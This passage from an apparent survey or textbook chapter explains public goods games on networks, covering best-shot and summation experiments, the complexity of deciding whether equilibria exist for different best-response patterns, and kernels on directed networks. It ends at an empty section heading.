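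Larger groups should find it harder to coordinate, but experiments on the volunteer's dilemma usually do not find that they provide the good less often.

### Best-shot on five-person networks

In *Experimental Games on Networks*, Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014) tested an indivisible best-shot good on three networks. A subject received 100 points if they or a neighbour contributed, and contributing cost 50 points. The networks differed by one or two links.

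| Network | Links | Sets of contributors in pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Green | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | ACE, AD, BE, BD |
| Orange | The same, plus B–D | ACE, AD, BE |
| Purple | A–B, B–C, B–D, D–E | ACE, ACD, BE |

In the treatment with full information, 40 students, divided into four pools of ten, played five practice rounds and then 40 paid rounds. Before each round, a computer split each pool into new groups of five, chose a network and assigned positions. The students knew the network and their position in it, and after each round they learned what their neighbours had done.

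Overall, 87.6% of individual choices matched the equilibrium in which A, C and E contribute. All five members of a group played it 52.5% of the time, and this share rose from 36.9% in the first 20 rounds to 68.1% in the last 20. If five people each independently followed the equilibrium 87.6% of the time, all five would do so 52% of the time, which is close to the observed figure.

An earlier version of the paper, *Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Games on Networks* (2012), reports that 54.1% of groups were in any pure equilibrium. The other equilibria therefore accounted for less than 2% of outcomes, even though those with two contributors would have given the group 400 points instead of 350.

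Charness and colleagues suggest that subjects accepted the lower total because mistakes do less damage with three contributors. On the Orange network, if A, C and E are the contributors and one of them fails to contribute, only that person loses, because B and D each have another contributor next to them. If B and E are the contributors and B fails, A and C lose the good as well. Charness and colleagues put each of these losses at 50 points, but A and C were free-riding, so they lose 100 each. This explanation fits Boncinelli and Pin's result that equilibria with the most contributors survive when the only common mistake is a failure to contribute.

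That result cannot fully explain the subjects' choices, because the Purple network has two equilibria with three contributors and subjects played only one of them. Charness and colleagues mention that ACE looks more symmetrical in the diagram.

Another possible explanation is that players expect people with one link to contribute, since they have the fewest others to rely on. On the Purple network, those people are A, C and E. On the other two networks, they are A and E, so B and D can free-ride, and C, who then has no contributing neighbour, has to contribute. This leads to ACE in all three networks. The explanation also fits C's behaviour. In the first 20 rounds, C contributed 90% of the time on the Purple network, where C has one link, but only 59% on the Orange network and 53% on the Green, where C has two. In the last 20 rounds, these figures rose to 98%, 77% and 81%.

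The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the same equilibrium limits the damage from mistakes and gives the work to people with few links.

### When subjects know only how many links they have

In two other best-shot treatments, each with 40 different students, subjects knew how many links they had but not which network they were on. The probability of the Orange network was 0.2 in one treatment and 0.8 in the other, and the other two networks were equally likely. These treatments test the model by Galeotti and colleagues, in which people with few links contribute and people with many free-ride.

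The probability of the Orange network matters most to players with two links. On that network, both of their neighbours have three links and so free-ride. In equilibrium, the chance that neither neighbour contributes is one in three when the Orange network has probability 0.2, so free-riding is better. The chance rises to two in three when the probability is 0.8, which makes contributing better.

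The table gives the percentage of choices in which subjects contributed. The expected loss is how many points a player would lose by making the wrong choice when everyone else follows the equilibrium.

| Probability of Orange | Links | Equilibrium choice | Contributed | Expected loss from the wrong choice |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 1 | Contribute | 95% | 50 |
| 0.2 | 2 | Free-ride | 28% | 17 |
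| 0.2 | 3 | Free-ride | 1% | 50 |
| 0.8 | 1 | Contribute | 93% | 36 |
| 0.8 | 2 | Contribute | 60% | 17 |
| 0.8 | 3 | Free-ride | 10% | 50 |

Subjects departed from the equilibrium prediction mainly where a wrong choice reduced their payoff only slightly. In the last ten rounds, 91% of choices in both treatments matched the equilibrium. In the treatment with probability 0.8, players with two links contributed 78% of the time in those rounds.

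This strongly supports the predicted effect of links under best-shot. It is weaker evidence that the rule itself matters, because the theory predicts that contributions fall with the number of links under summation too.

### A game in which contributions encourage one another

Charness and colleagues ran the same networks with a different payoff. An inactive subject received 50 points, and an active one received 33.3 points for each active neighbour. A subject therefore earned more by being active only if at least two neighbours were active. Actions are strategic complements under this payoff, as they are under weakest-link, but it matches neither weakest-link nor summation as defined earlier.

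On the Orange network, B, C and D can all be active and earn 66.7 points each, or everyone can stay inactive and earn 50. With full information, B, C and D were active 74% of the time, and three of the four subject pools coordinated well on the efficient equilibrium. Moving to that equilibrium makes nobody worse off. But under best-shot, moving from ACE to BE on the same network would turn B from a free-rider into a contributor. The same population can therefore choose an efficient equilibrium in one game and not in the other, even if they care equally about the group in both.

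Uncertainty made the better equilibrium hard to sustain. When the Orange network had probability 0.8, activity in the last ten rounds fell to 4% among subjects with two links and 15% among those with three. Charness and colleagues then raised the probability to 0.95 in a treatment with 40 new subjects. Activity was similar at first to that under certainty but declined over time.

A related problem can arise under summation if the group gets the good only when total contributions reach a threshold. According to *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups are much less likely to reach the threshold when they are uncertain what it is.

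In further experiments with this game, Charness and colleagues found that extra links made the better equilibrium easier to reach. On a network of 20 people, 25% of those with two links were active, compared with 61% of those with three and 81% of those with four. On two networks with seven more links, about 90% of subjects with two links were active, as were almost all of those with more. Each of the three networks had 60 subjects, in three sessions. Extra links encourage activity in this game because active neighbours make a person's own activity worthwhile, whereas under best-shot they make it unnecessary.

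### Summation on four-person networks

Rosenkranz and Weitzel (2011), in *Network Structure and Strategic Investments*, tested Bramoullé and Kranton's summation model with 300 subjects. They used all six connected networks of four people. Subjects could contribute any amount from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the payoff in points was

72.13 × ln(1 + own contribution + neighbours' contributions) − 36.07 × own contribution

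The stand-alone level is 1. A player who provides it alone earns 13.9 points, while a free-rider earns 50 with one contributing neighbour, 79 with two and 100 with three.

Groups and positions stayed the same for 20 rounds on each network. After each round, subjects saw what all four members had contributed and earned. Rosenkranz and Weitzel treated the first five rounds as practice and analysed the rest. In the table, a group counts as close to an equilibrium if its contributions satisfy the equilibrium conditions to within 0.1.

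| Network | Exactly in equilibrium | Exactly or close | Contributions of zero | Average payoff | Average payoff in the best equilibrium |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Star | 4.7% | 5.8% | 16% | 34.4 | 41.0 |
| Line | 0.5% | 2.1% | 17% | 34.2 | 39.3 |
| Kite | 1.3% | 3.4% | 28% | 36.8 | 41.0 |
| Ring | 0.4% | 1.8% | 22% | 37.5 | 46.6 |
| Ring with one diagonal link | 2.3% | 3.3% | 29% | 40.0 | 46.6 |
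| Everyone linked | 5.4% | 16.0% | 36% | 41.0 | 41.0 |

Across all networks, groups were exactly in equilibrium only 2.4% of the time. Individual subjects chose the exact best response to their neighbours' current contributions 17% of the time and came close 31% of the time. Equilibrium is rarer because it requires all four group members to choose their exact best response in the same round.

When everyone was linked, payoffs began above 50 and ended below 35. The average matched the equilibrium payoff only because it combined early cooperation with later underprovision. If all four players had contributed 1, they would have earned 80 points each.

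When the game ran longer, for 40 rounds, on the ring and the fully linked network, more groups kept contributions above the equilibrium level. Members of a fixed group have a reason to cooperate that a one-round model leaves out, because the others can respond to a low contribution by contributing less later.

### Which summation equilibria appeared

The few equilibria that groups reached fit the theory of stability. On the star, the three leaves contributed in every equilibrium reached. Groups never reached the equilibrium in which only the centre contributes, although it gives the group a higher payoff. On the ring, groups never shared equally, even approximately.

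Rosenkranz and Weitzel also looked for groups that stayed in the same equilibrium for at least three rounds. They found five such cases, four on the star and one on the ring with a diagonal link. In all five, every free-rider had at least two contributing neighbours, as stability requires. Allowing deviations of up to 0.1 raised the number to nine, of which seven were at stable equilibria. The nine cases covered only 45 of the 3,360 rounds analysed.

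On the kite, average contributions were far from the stable set of equilibria described earlier, in which the person with three links free-rides. That person gave about a third of a unit on average, as did each of the two people who together give one unit in those equilibria. The person with one link gave 0.56 instead of 1.

Across the networks, people with more links still contributed less and earned more. In the star, the leaves contributed 0.56 and earned 24 on average, while the centre contributed 0.34 and earned 66. Rosenkranz and Weitzel also measured attitudes to risk with a questionnaire and, for about half of the subjects, a lottery, but these attitudes did not help to explain contributions.

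Adding links raised average payoffs in the order the theory predicts for this benefit function. Payoffs rose from the star to the kite to the ring with a diagonal, and from the line to the ring to the ring with a diagonal. By the last five rounds, several of these differences were no longer statistically significant, because contributions had fallen most among people with more than one link.

### How much of the difference comes from the rule

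Groups reached an equilibrium far more often in the best-shot experiment than in the summation one, but the two designs differ in several ways.

| | Charness and colleagues, full information | Rosenkranz and Weitzel |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Best-shot | Summation |
| People in a group | 5 | 4 |
| Possible contributions | 2 | 101 |
| Groups | New each round | Fixed for 20 rounds |
| Feedback | Neighbours' choices | Everyone's contributions and payoffs |
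| Chance that random choices form a pure equilibrium | About 10% | At most about 0.2% |
| Groups in a pure equilibrium | 54% | 2.4% |

The number of possible contributions alone has a large effect on how often groups reach an exact equilibrium. A subject who gives 0.9 instead of 1 takes the group out of equilibrium, while the best-shot subjects could not make such a small mistake. So the gap between 54% and 2.4% does not show that best-shot is easier to play.

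What people can observe also affects how much they contribute. Charness and colleagues describe a summation experiment by Fatas, Meléndez-Jiménez and Solaz in which four people shared the same good, and links determined only whose past contributions they could see. Contributions were 30–40% higher on the star and the fully linked network than on the line and the ring. In the star and the fully linked network, at least one person could see everyone else's contributions, and everyone else could see that person's.

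The clearest evidence of the summation rule's effect comes from the fully linked network in Rosenkranz and Weitzel's experiment, where groups were exactly in equilibrium in 30 rounds. In 19 of them, one person gave 1 and the others gave nothing, even though summation allowed them to share the contribution. This outcome would also be an equilibrium under best-shot. In the other 11, two or more people split the contribution, which is an equilibrium only under summation.

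## General aggregation functions with a yes-or-no contribution

When links run both ways, best-shot and summation have a pure equilibrium on every network, but some other rules do not. Papadimitriou and Peng consider an indivisible good, where a player enjoys an amount X(k) when k people contribute among the player and their neighbours. X is measured in the same units as the cost p of contributing, and can be any function that never falls as k rises.

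### From a function to a pattern

A player with k contributing neighbours enjoys X(k) by staying out and X(k + 1) by contributing. The player therefore contributes if

X(k + 1) − X(k) > p

Papadimitriou and Peng assume that the two sides are never equal. The player's choices for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on can be written as a sequence, with 1 for contributing and 0 for not contributing. Gilboa and Nisan (2022), in *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs*, call this sequence a best-response pattern. The pattern and the network together determine all the pure equilibria.

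| Amount enjoyed, X(k) | Cost p | Gain from contributing at k = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Pattern |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Best-shot: 1 if anyone contributes | 0.5 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1,0,0,0,… |
| Sum: k | 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1,1,1,1,… |
| Sum: k | 1.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0,0,0,0,… |
| √k | 0.35 | 1, 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 | 1,1,0,0,… |
| √k | 0.5 | 1, 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 | 1,0,0,0,… |
| k² | 4 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0,0,1,1,… |
| 1 if at least two contribute | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0,1,0,0,… |
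| 1 if one or two contribute, 2 if more do | 0.5 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1,0,1,0,0,… |

Under the plain sum without diminishing benefits, other people's choices don't affect a player's decision. At p = 0.5 everyone contributes, and at p = 1.5 nobody does, even though each contribution in a ring would give three people a benefit of 1 each. If a good needs at least two contributors, its pattern starts with 0 because a lone contribution achieves nothing.

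The CES rule turns k contributions of 1 into k^(1/ρ), which gives √k when ρ = 2 and k² when ρ = ½. When ρ is above 1, each further contributor adds less than the last, so the pattern can switch only from 1 to 0. When ρ is between 0 and 1, each adds more, so it can switch only from 0 to 1. The patterns in the last two rows of the table switch more than once, so they need a rule outside the CES family. The weakest-link rule does not fit the framework on a network, because a player's response depends on both how many neighbours contribute and how many don't.

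For an indivisible good, best-shot is the same function as a sum capped at one unit. The two differ only for divisible goods. For example, if two people each give half a unit, the capped sum is one unit but the best shot is half a unit.

Different functions can also share a pattern, as best-shot and √k do at p = 0.5. They then have the same pure equilibria on every network, but may rank them differently by total payoff. In the earlier ring of six, two opposite contributors give a higher total payoff than three alternate ones under best-shot (5 against 4.5). Under √k, the three alternate contributors give the higher total (5.74 against 5), because the free-riders benefit from a second contributing neighbour.

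### Patterns that switch from 1 to 0

A decreasing pattern has t 1s followed by 0s, so a player contributes if fewer than t neighbours do. Klimm and Stahlberg proved that games with decreasing patterns always have a pure equilibrium. They also showed that players reach an equilibrium from any starting point after a number of best responses that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. *A Characterization of Complexity in Public Goods Games* (Gilboa, 2023) combines their existence result with new results on other patterns.

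The argument treats the game as a congestion game, in which players choose which roads to use and the delay on a road depends only on how many people use it. Each link is a road, and a player who contributes uses all of their own links. A link causes no delay if only one of the two players it connects uses it, and a delay of 1 for each if both do. A player who stays out uses a private road with a delay of t − ½. A contributor's total delay therefore equals their number of contributing neighbours, so contributing gives the shorter delay exactly when that number is below t.

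Every congestion game has a potential function, like the one used earlier for summation. Here it is

Q = (t − ½) × (number of contributors) − (number of links between two contributors)

If a player with k contributing neighbours starts to contribute, Q changes by t − ½ − k, which is positive exactly when the player wants to contribute. Stopping likewise raises Q when the player wants to stop. Each switch to a best response raises Q by at least ½, and Q cannot rise forever, so the players must reach an equilibrium.

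The star with three leaves shows how this works for the pattern 1,1,0,0,…, where t = 2.

| Move | Who then contributes | Q |
|---|---|---:|
| Start | Nobody | 0 |
| The centre starts | Centre | 1.5 |
| A leaf starts | Centre and one leaf | 2 |
| Another leaf starts | Centre and two leaves | 2.5 |
| The last leaf starts | Everyone | 3 |
| The centre stops | Three leaves | 4.5 |

This is the only pure equilibrium. Under best-shot, there is also an equilibrium in which only the centre contributes, but with this pattern a leaf still wants to contribute when the centre does.

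With n players and L links, Q always lies between −L and (t − ½)n. The players therefore need at most (2t − 1)n + 2L best responses. For the star, this limit is 18. The argument also works if players have different values of t, with each contributor adding their own t − ½ to Q.

Gilboa and Nisan had earlier found a method for the pattern 1,1,0,0,… that starts from a maximal independent set. Everyone with exactly one contributing neighbour then also contributes. If a member of the original set ends up with two or more contributing neighbours, at least two of those neighbours replace that member in the set, so the set grows, which can happen at most n times. They suspected that the pattern 1,1,1,0,0,… was easy too but could not prove it. The congestion-game argument covers this pattern and every other decreasing one.

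### Links of different strengths

Klimm and Stahlberg also let links have weights, so that a contributing neighbour joined by a link of weight 5 counts as five contributors. If Q subtracts the weights of the links between contributors, it still rises with every best response, and a pure equilibrium still exists, but finding one is PLS-complete. PLS is a class of problems where the goal is to find a solution that no single small change can improve. No quick method is known for any PLS-complete problem, and finding one would give a quick method for every problem in PLS.

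The difficulty is that Q may have to increase by a very large amount. A weight of about a million billion takes only 16 digits to write down, but Q might reach that value in steps of ½.

This can happen only if the players' thresholds are also large. If everyone stops contributing once they count two contributors, a link of weight 1,000 has the same effect as one of weight 2. Lowering all larger weights to 2 therefore changes nobody's decision, and the number of steps is again modest. Under best-shot, the weights make no difference.

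### Patterns that switch from 0 to 1

If the pattern starts with 0, it is always an equilibrium for nobody to contribute. Researchers therefore ask whether a non-trivial equilibrium exists, meaning one in which at least one person contributes.

This is easy to decide for an increasing pattern. Suppose a player wants to contribute exactly when at least two neighbours do. We can start with everyone contributing and repeatedly remove anyone with fewer than two contributing neighbours, until there is nobody left to remove. The result is an equilibrium, because only the remaining players have enough contributing neighbours to want to contribute. It has the most contributors of any equilibrium, because this process never removes a player who contributes in some equilibrium.

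In the second game Charness and colleagues tested, contributions encouraged one another, and the pattern was 0,0,1,1,…. On their Orange network, A and E leave first because they have only one link each, and B, C and D remain. On the Green network, a line of five, everyone eventually leaves, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

### The pattern that alternates forever

Papadimitriou and Peng found a more surprising easy case. Under the pattern 1,0,1,0,1,0,…, a player contributes if an even number of neighbours do. In equilibrium, every player has an odd number of contributors among themselves and their neighbours. This gives one equation per player, which depends only on whether a sum is odd or even, and a computer can solve them quickly by eliminating one unknown at a time.

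The same equations describe the puzzle Lights Out, in which pressing a light switches that light and its neighbours, and the aim is to turn off all the lights when every one starts on. The equations have a solution on every network with two-way links, so an equilibrium always exists on these networks.

### A good that needs two contributors

Suppose a player enjoys the good only if at least two people among the player and their neighbours contribute. The player then contributes only when exactly one neighbour does, because a contribution achieves nothing if no neighbour contributes and is unnecessary if two or more do. The pattern for 0, 1, 2, 3, … contributing neighbours is therefore 0,1,0,0,….

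Whether a line of players has a non-trivial equilibrium depends on its length, as Gilboa and Nisan show. Number the players from one end.

1. If player 1 stays out, so must player 2, because otherwise player 1 would have exactly one contributing neighbour and want to contribute. By the same reasoning player 3 must stay out, and so on down the line. In a non-trivial equilibrium, player 1 therefore contributes.
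2. Player 1 needs one contributing neighbour, so player 2 contributes too. Player 2 can have only one, so player 3 stays out.
3. Player 3 already has one contributing neighbour and would contribute unless there were a second, so player 4 contributes. Player 4 needs a contributing neighbour, so player 5 also contributes. Player 6 stays out, and the sequence 1,1,0 repeats.

The line must end with a pair of contributors. If it ended after only one of the pair, that player would have no contributing neighbour and would stop contributing. If it ended with a player who stays out, that player would have one contributing neighbour and would start contributing. The length must therefore leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, as 2, 5 and 8 do.

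In a line of five players, four contributors can provide the good to everyone, but in a line of four, nobody provides it in the only equilibrium. All four players would be better off if everyone contributed, since each would get a net payoff of 1 − p. But the two middle players would then stop contributing, because each would have two contributing neighbours.

A ring has a non-trivial equilibrium only if its length is a multiple of 3. If everyone is linked to everyone else, any two players can contribute, whatever the size of the group.

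### Why there is no general shortcut

Papadimitriou and Peng suspected that no such simple test exists for networks in general, and Gilboa and Nisan proved that deciding whether a non-trivial equilibrium exists under this pattern is NP-complete. The problem is therefore NP-hard, like finding the best-shot equilibrium with the fewest contributors, and it is also in NP, because a proposed equilibrium is easy to check one player at a time.

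Their proof starts from a logic puzzle that is itself NP-complete. Each condition in the puzzle lists three statements, such as "A is true" or "B is false", and exactly one of the three must hold. For each condition, Gilboa and Nisan create a group of nine players:

- three statement players, one for each statement
- three partners, one for each statement player
- three inner players, one for each of these pairs

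The statement players are linked to one another and to all three partners. The inner players are linked to one another, and each is linked to both members of their own pair. If anyone in the group contributes in equilibrium, exactly one statement player does, along with that player's partner and the inner players of the other two pairs.

The same statement can appear in several conditions, and it must be true in all of them or in none. To ensure this, Gilboa and Nisan add a go-between linked only to two statement players who represent the same statement. The go-between cannot contribute in equilibrium. It would contribute only if exactly one neighbour did, but that neighbour already has a contributing partner and would stop if the go-between contributed as well. The go-between stays out only if both statement players contribute or neither does, so the two must make the same choice.

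Similar links force a statement and its opposite to have different values. They also ensure that if any group has contributors, every group does. The network then has a non-trivial equilibrium exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Papadimitriou and Peng state that finding a Pareto-optimal pure equilibrium of this game is NP-hard. An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if no player can be made better off without making another worse off. If each equilibrium is compared only with other equilibria, the hardness follows from Gilboa and Nisan's result. Every non-trivial equilibrium makes some players better off than the trivial one and nobody worse off, so finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium would reveal whether a non-trivial one exists.

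### A network with no pure equilibrium

When the pattern starts with 0, a pure equilibrium always exists, though players may fail to provide the good. Under the pattern 1,0,1,0,0,…, a player contributes if either no neighbours or exactly two do, and there may be no pure equilibrium. This pattern could arise if one person can run a basic clinic and a third makes surgery possible, while a second or fourth adds nothing.

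Many networks still have an equilibrium under this pattern. In a ring, there is an equilibrium in which everyone contributes, because each player has exactly two contributing neighbours. A line of three has an equilibrium in which only the middle player contributes, and a line of four has one in which only the two end players do. Gilboa shows that lines of every length have an equilibrium.

Gilboa's example of a network without an equilibrium is a chain of four triangles, each sharing one player with the next. Three of the nine players are shared, and they are labeled S₁, S₂ and S₃ in order along the chain. M₁ is the third member of the triangle containing S₁ and S₂, and M₂ is the third member of the triangle containing S₂ and S₃. Each end triangle has two other players.

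First, S₁ must contribute. Suppose S₁ stays out.

- The two players at that end of the chain then have only each other to consider, so exactly one of them contributes.
- If exactly one of M₁ and S₂ also contributes, S₁ has two contributing neighbours and wants to contribute.
- If neither M₁ nor S₂ contributes, M₁ has no contributing neighbours and wants to start.
- If both contribute, M₁ has exactly one contributing neighbour and wants to stop.

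Every case leads to a contradiction. By symmetry, S₃ must contribute too.

If the middle player, S₂, stays out, then M₁ and M₂ each have one contributing neighbour and also stay out. S₂ then has two contributing neighbours, S₁ and S₃, and wants to contribute. But if S₂ contributes, M₁ and M₂ each have two contributing neighbours and contribute too. S₂ then has four contributing neighbours and wants to stop. There is therefore no pure equilibrium.

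The result depends on what a player does when four neighbours contribute. The shorter pattern has a 0 for this case and has no equilibrium on this network. The pattern that alternates forever has a 1, so everyone contributing is an equilibrium, because every player in the chain has either two or four neighbours.

### Every other finite pattern

A pattern is finite if it contains finitely many 1s, so nobody wants to contribute once enough of their neighbours do. Gilboa and Nisan proved that deciding whether a non-trivial equilibrium exists is NP-complete for many finite patterns that are not decreasing, including all those that start with 0 or with 1,1. Gilboa proved it for the rest. For example, of the 32 patterns whose 1s all lie among the first five entries, six are decreasing and therefore easy, and the problem is NP-complete for the other 26.

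Two constructions show that if the problem is hard for one pattern, it is also hard for another. The first duplicates every player and links each copy to both copies of every neighbour. The two copies of a player have the same neighbours, so they make the same choice in equilibrium. Everyone therefore has an even number of contributing neighbours, and only the pattern's entries for even numbers matter.

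A good that needs three contributors has the pattern 0,0,1,0,0,…. Its entries for 0, 2, 4 and 6 contributing neighbours are 0,1,0,0, which is the pattern of a good that needs two. A quick method for goods that need three contributors would therefore also work for goods that need two. In the same way, 1,0,0,0,1,0,0,… is as hard as 1,0,1,0,0,….

Duplication does not help with 1,0,0,1,0,0,…, because taking every other entry gives 1,0,0,0,…, the best-shot pattern, which is easy. For such cases, Gilboa attaches extra players to the network so that everyone has one additional neighbour who always contributes. The original players then respond as if the first entry of the pattern were missing, which leaves 0,0,1,0,0,…, a hard pattern.

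The shorter pattern allows an equilibrium in which none of the original players contribute. To exclude it, Gilboa builds one network for each original player, with additions that force that player to contribute. The original network has a non-trivial equilibrium if at least one of the new networks has an equilibrium. This proof is a Turing reduction because it uses the answers for several networks. It is slightly weaker than a proof that needs only one network, but it still means that a quick method for the new pattern would give a quick method for every problem in NP.

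NP-completeness describes how hard the problem becomes on the worst networks as they grow. A computer can quickly solve the nine-player chain by checking all 512 combinations of choices, and lines and rings of any length follow simple rules. The results show that an equilibrium exists under best-shot because of special features of its pattern. Best-shot is easy because a player who has stopped contributing never wants to start again when more neighbours contribute.

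### Players with different patterns

If the players' patterns differ, even a two-player game can lack a pure equilibrium. Suppose Ann contributes only if Bob does, while Bob contributes only if Ann does not. If both contribute, Bob wants to stop. If only Ann contributes, she wants to stop, and if only Bob contributes, Ann wants to start. If neither contributes, Bob wants to start.

The problem arises when some players have an increasing pattern and others have a decreasing one. If everyone's pattern is decreasing, Q still guarantees an equilibrium when the thresholds differ. If everyone's pattern is increasing, you can still find the equilibrium with the most contributors by removing players one at a time.

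Yu, Zhou, Brantingham and Vorobeychik proved that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete when players can have different patterns. An early version of their paper also claimed this for identical players, but Yang and Wang found an error in that proof. Yang and Wang proved the result for identical players in games with ties, where a player can be indifferent between contributing and staying out. A pattern of 0s and 1s cannot describe such a game, because a tie gives a player two best responses. Gilboa and Nisan therefore still had to prove that the problem is hard for identical players without ties.

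Papadimitriou and Peng show how one long pattern shared by all players can replace a different pattern for each player. In a network of n players, they attach n helpers to player 1, 2n to player 2, 3n to player 3 and so on, with each helper linked only to that player. The common pattern starts with 1,1, so the helpers always contribute. Player 1 then has at least n contributing neighbours, player 2 at least 2n, and player 3 at least 3n. The common pattern can therefore contain player 1's own pattern from position n onwards, player 2's from position 2n, and so on.

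With three players, this takes 3 + 6 + 9 = 18 helpers, and the players read their patterns from positions 3, 6 and 9. Identical players can therefore behave in arbitrarily different ways if the network gives them different numbers of neighbours. However, the common pattern has to grow with the network, whereas Gilboa's result applies to each finite pattern separately, with the pattern fixed before the network is chosen.

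### Infinite patterns

On any one network, only finitely many entries matter, because no player can have more contributing neighbours than there are other players. Infinite patterns still need separate treatment, because the problem for a given pattern covers networks of every size. For example, cutting the alternating pattern short turns an easy problem into an NP-complete one, even though the two patterns differ only on networks where some player has enough neighbours to reach the cut.

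Apart from the alternating pattern, the infinite patterns known to be easy are those that consist of 1s only or switch once from 0 to 1. Many others are known to be hard:

- In the networks that Gilboa builds for the pattern 1,0,1,0,0,…, nobody has more than six neighbours. Any pattern that begins 1,0,1,0,0,0,0 is therefore NP-complete, whatever follows. It remains so with any number of extra 1,0 pairs at the start.
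- In Gilboa and Nisan's construction for a good that needs two contributors, nobody needs more than 13 neighbours. Any pattern that begins with 0,1 and then has twelve 0s is therefore NP-complete.
- Duplicating the players shows that a pattern is NP-complete if every other entry, starting with the first, spells out a hard pattern. The entries in between can be anything, so 0,1,1,1,0,1,0,1,0,1,… is hard even though it never stops returning to 1.

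The published version of *A Characterization of Complexity in Public Goods Games* (Gilboa, 2024) still leaves open the remaining infinite patterns and the full classification of games with ties.

None of these results covers the pattern 1,0,1,1,1,…, under which a player contributes unless exactly one neighbour does. If every player has at least two neighbours, everyone contributing is an equilibrium. The open cases are therefore networks where some players have only one neighbour, because those players would stop contributing if everyone else contributed.

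## One-way links: when pure equilibria disappear

The links so far have run both ways, so any two linked players could benefit from each other. But many real benefits flow in only one direction. If a city cuts its air pollution, the cities downwind breathe cleaner air, but those upwind gain nothing. Papadimitriou and Peng give this example and also consider lifts to work. A driver can pick up a colleague who lives along the route, but that colleague may never pass the driver's house. Richefort and Point, in *Governing a Common-Pool Resource in a Directed Network*, study cities in a river basin that benefit from wetlands conserved upstream. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks*, add the example of influencers, who inform their followers without learning from them.

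A player's suppliers are the people whose contributions that player can enjoy. With two-way links, they are simply the player's neighbours.

### Three players in a ring

Suppose three people each write a blog. Player 2 reads player 1's, player 3 reads player 2's, and player 1 reads player 3's, so each has one supplier. If the good is divisible, the rule is summation and the stand-alone level is 1, each player tops up the supplier's contribution to 1:

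- g₂ = 1 − g₁
- g₃ = 1 − g₂ = g₁
- g₁ = 1 − g₃ = 1 − g₁

The last line holds only if g₁ is ½, so everyone gives ½ in the only equilibrium. The three give 1.5 units in total and nobody specialises, whereas with two-way links they could have split a single unit in any way.

Now suppose the rule is best-shot and the good is indivisible, worth 1 and costing c. If player 1 contributes, player 2 free-rides, so player 3 contributes and player 1 wants to stop. If player 1 doesn't contribute, player 2 does, so player 3 free-rides and player 1 wants to contribute. Player 1 wants to switch in both cases, so there is no pure equilibrium.

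Players who take turns reach an equilibrium within two rounds when links are two-way, but they never reach one in this ring. If players 1 and 2 are contributing, player 2 stops, player 3 starts, player 1 stops, player 2 starts, player 3 stops and player 1 starts, so players 1 and 2 are contributing again.

The ring has a mixed equilibrium in which everyone contributes with probability 1 − c, because each player in effect faces a two-person volunteer's dilemma with their supplier. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues, 2025) finds the same result. At c = ½, each player goes without the good a quarter of the time. Two people in that dilemma could agree on a volunteer, but serving all three players in the ring takes two contributors, and one of them always supplies the other, who would rather stop contributing.

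The two cases differ partly because the good is divisible in one and indivisible in the other. Under best-shot, making the good divisible does not create a pure equilibrium, because players still give either the stand-alone level or nothing. Under summation, an indivisible good causes the same cycle as best-shot if the second unit is worth less than it costs. The players can settle on each giving half the stand-alone level only because the good is divisible and contributions add up.

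### Why a jump matters

Under summation, if player 1 in the ring contributes x, player 2 responds with 1 − x and player 3 with x, so player 1's best response is 1 − x. That response falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as x rises from 0 to 1, so at some point it must equal x.

Under best-shot with b(X) = 2√X and c = 1, the critical level is ¼. Suppose player 1 gives x. If x is below ¼, player 2 gives 1 and player 3 gives nothing, so player 1's best response is to give 1. If x is above ¼, player 1's best response is to give nothing. The best response jumps from 1 to 0 and never equals x, so there is no pure equilibrium.

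By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function that maps every list of numbers between 0 and 1 to a list of the same kind leaves at least one list unchanged. Best responses under summation form such a function on any network, whichever way the links run, so a pure equilibrium always exists.

Best-shot has pure equilibria on two-way networks for a different reason. A contributor's neighbours all free-ride, so they never give the contributor a reason to stop. With one-way links, a contributor may be able to benefit from a neighbour who does not benefit in return. That neighbour may still need to contribute, and the original contributor would then stop.

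### Which networks have a pure equilibrium

In a pure best-shot equilibrium with one-way links, no contributor supplies another, and everyone else has at least one contributing supplier. Graph theorists call such a set of contributors a kernel. Huang and colleagues show that kernels also correspond exactly to the specialised equilibria under summation.

Richardson proved in 1946 that a network has a kernel if it has no odd cycle, which is a path along the links that returns to its start through an odd number of players. In a one-way ring of four, for example, either pair of opposite players can contribute. Under summation, contributions of g, 1 − g, g and 1 − g around the ring are an equilibrium for any g from 0 to 1, and the two cases above are the ends of this range, g = 0 and g = 1.

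A network with an odd cycle can still have a pure equilibrium. If player 1 in the ring of three also reads the blog of an outsider who reads none of the three players' blogs, the outsider contributes, player 1 free-rides, player 2 contributes and player 3 free-rides.

If there are no cycles, the equilibrium is unique and both rules lead to the same contributions. Players without suppliers contribute the stand-alone level, and anyone they supply contributes nothing. Once these players are set aside, the same reasoning applies to the rest. At each step a player receives either nothing or at least the full stand-alone level, so the player's decision is the same under a sum or a maximum.

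Wind is an easy case. If city A is upwind of B and B is upwind of C, then A is also upwind of C, so only cities with nobody upwind contribute. Papadimitriou and Peng acknowledge that their difficult cases do not arise on such networks. Blogs and lifts can form cycles more easily.

Making links two-way can create equilibria. If player 1 in the ring of three also reads player 2's blog, player 2 can supply both of the others, so there is an equilibrium in which only player 2 contributes. Huang and colleagues prove that making one-way links two-way never removes a specialised equilibrium. Contributors in such an equilibrium had no links to each other in either direction, so none of them gains a contributing supplier, and free-riders never receive less. They conclude that the change raises welfare, which is true under summation if a free-rider gains another contributing supplier. Under best-shot,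 a second contributing supplier adds no benefit.

They also report a 1990 result by de la Vega on random networks. If each possible one-way link exists with the same fixed probability, the chance that the network has a kernel approaches 1 as the number of players grows. Because the probability is fixed, the average number of suppliers per player grows too, so the result does not cover large networks where each player has only a few suppliers.

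### Whether players reach the equilibrium

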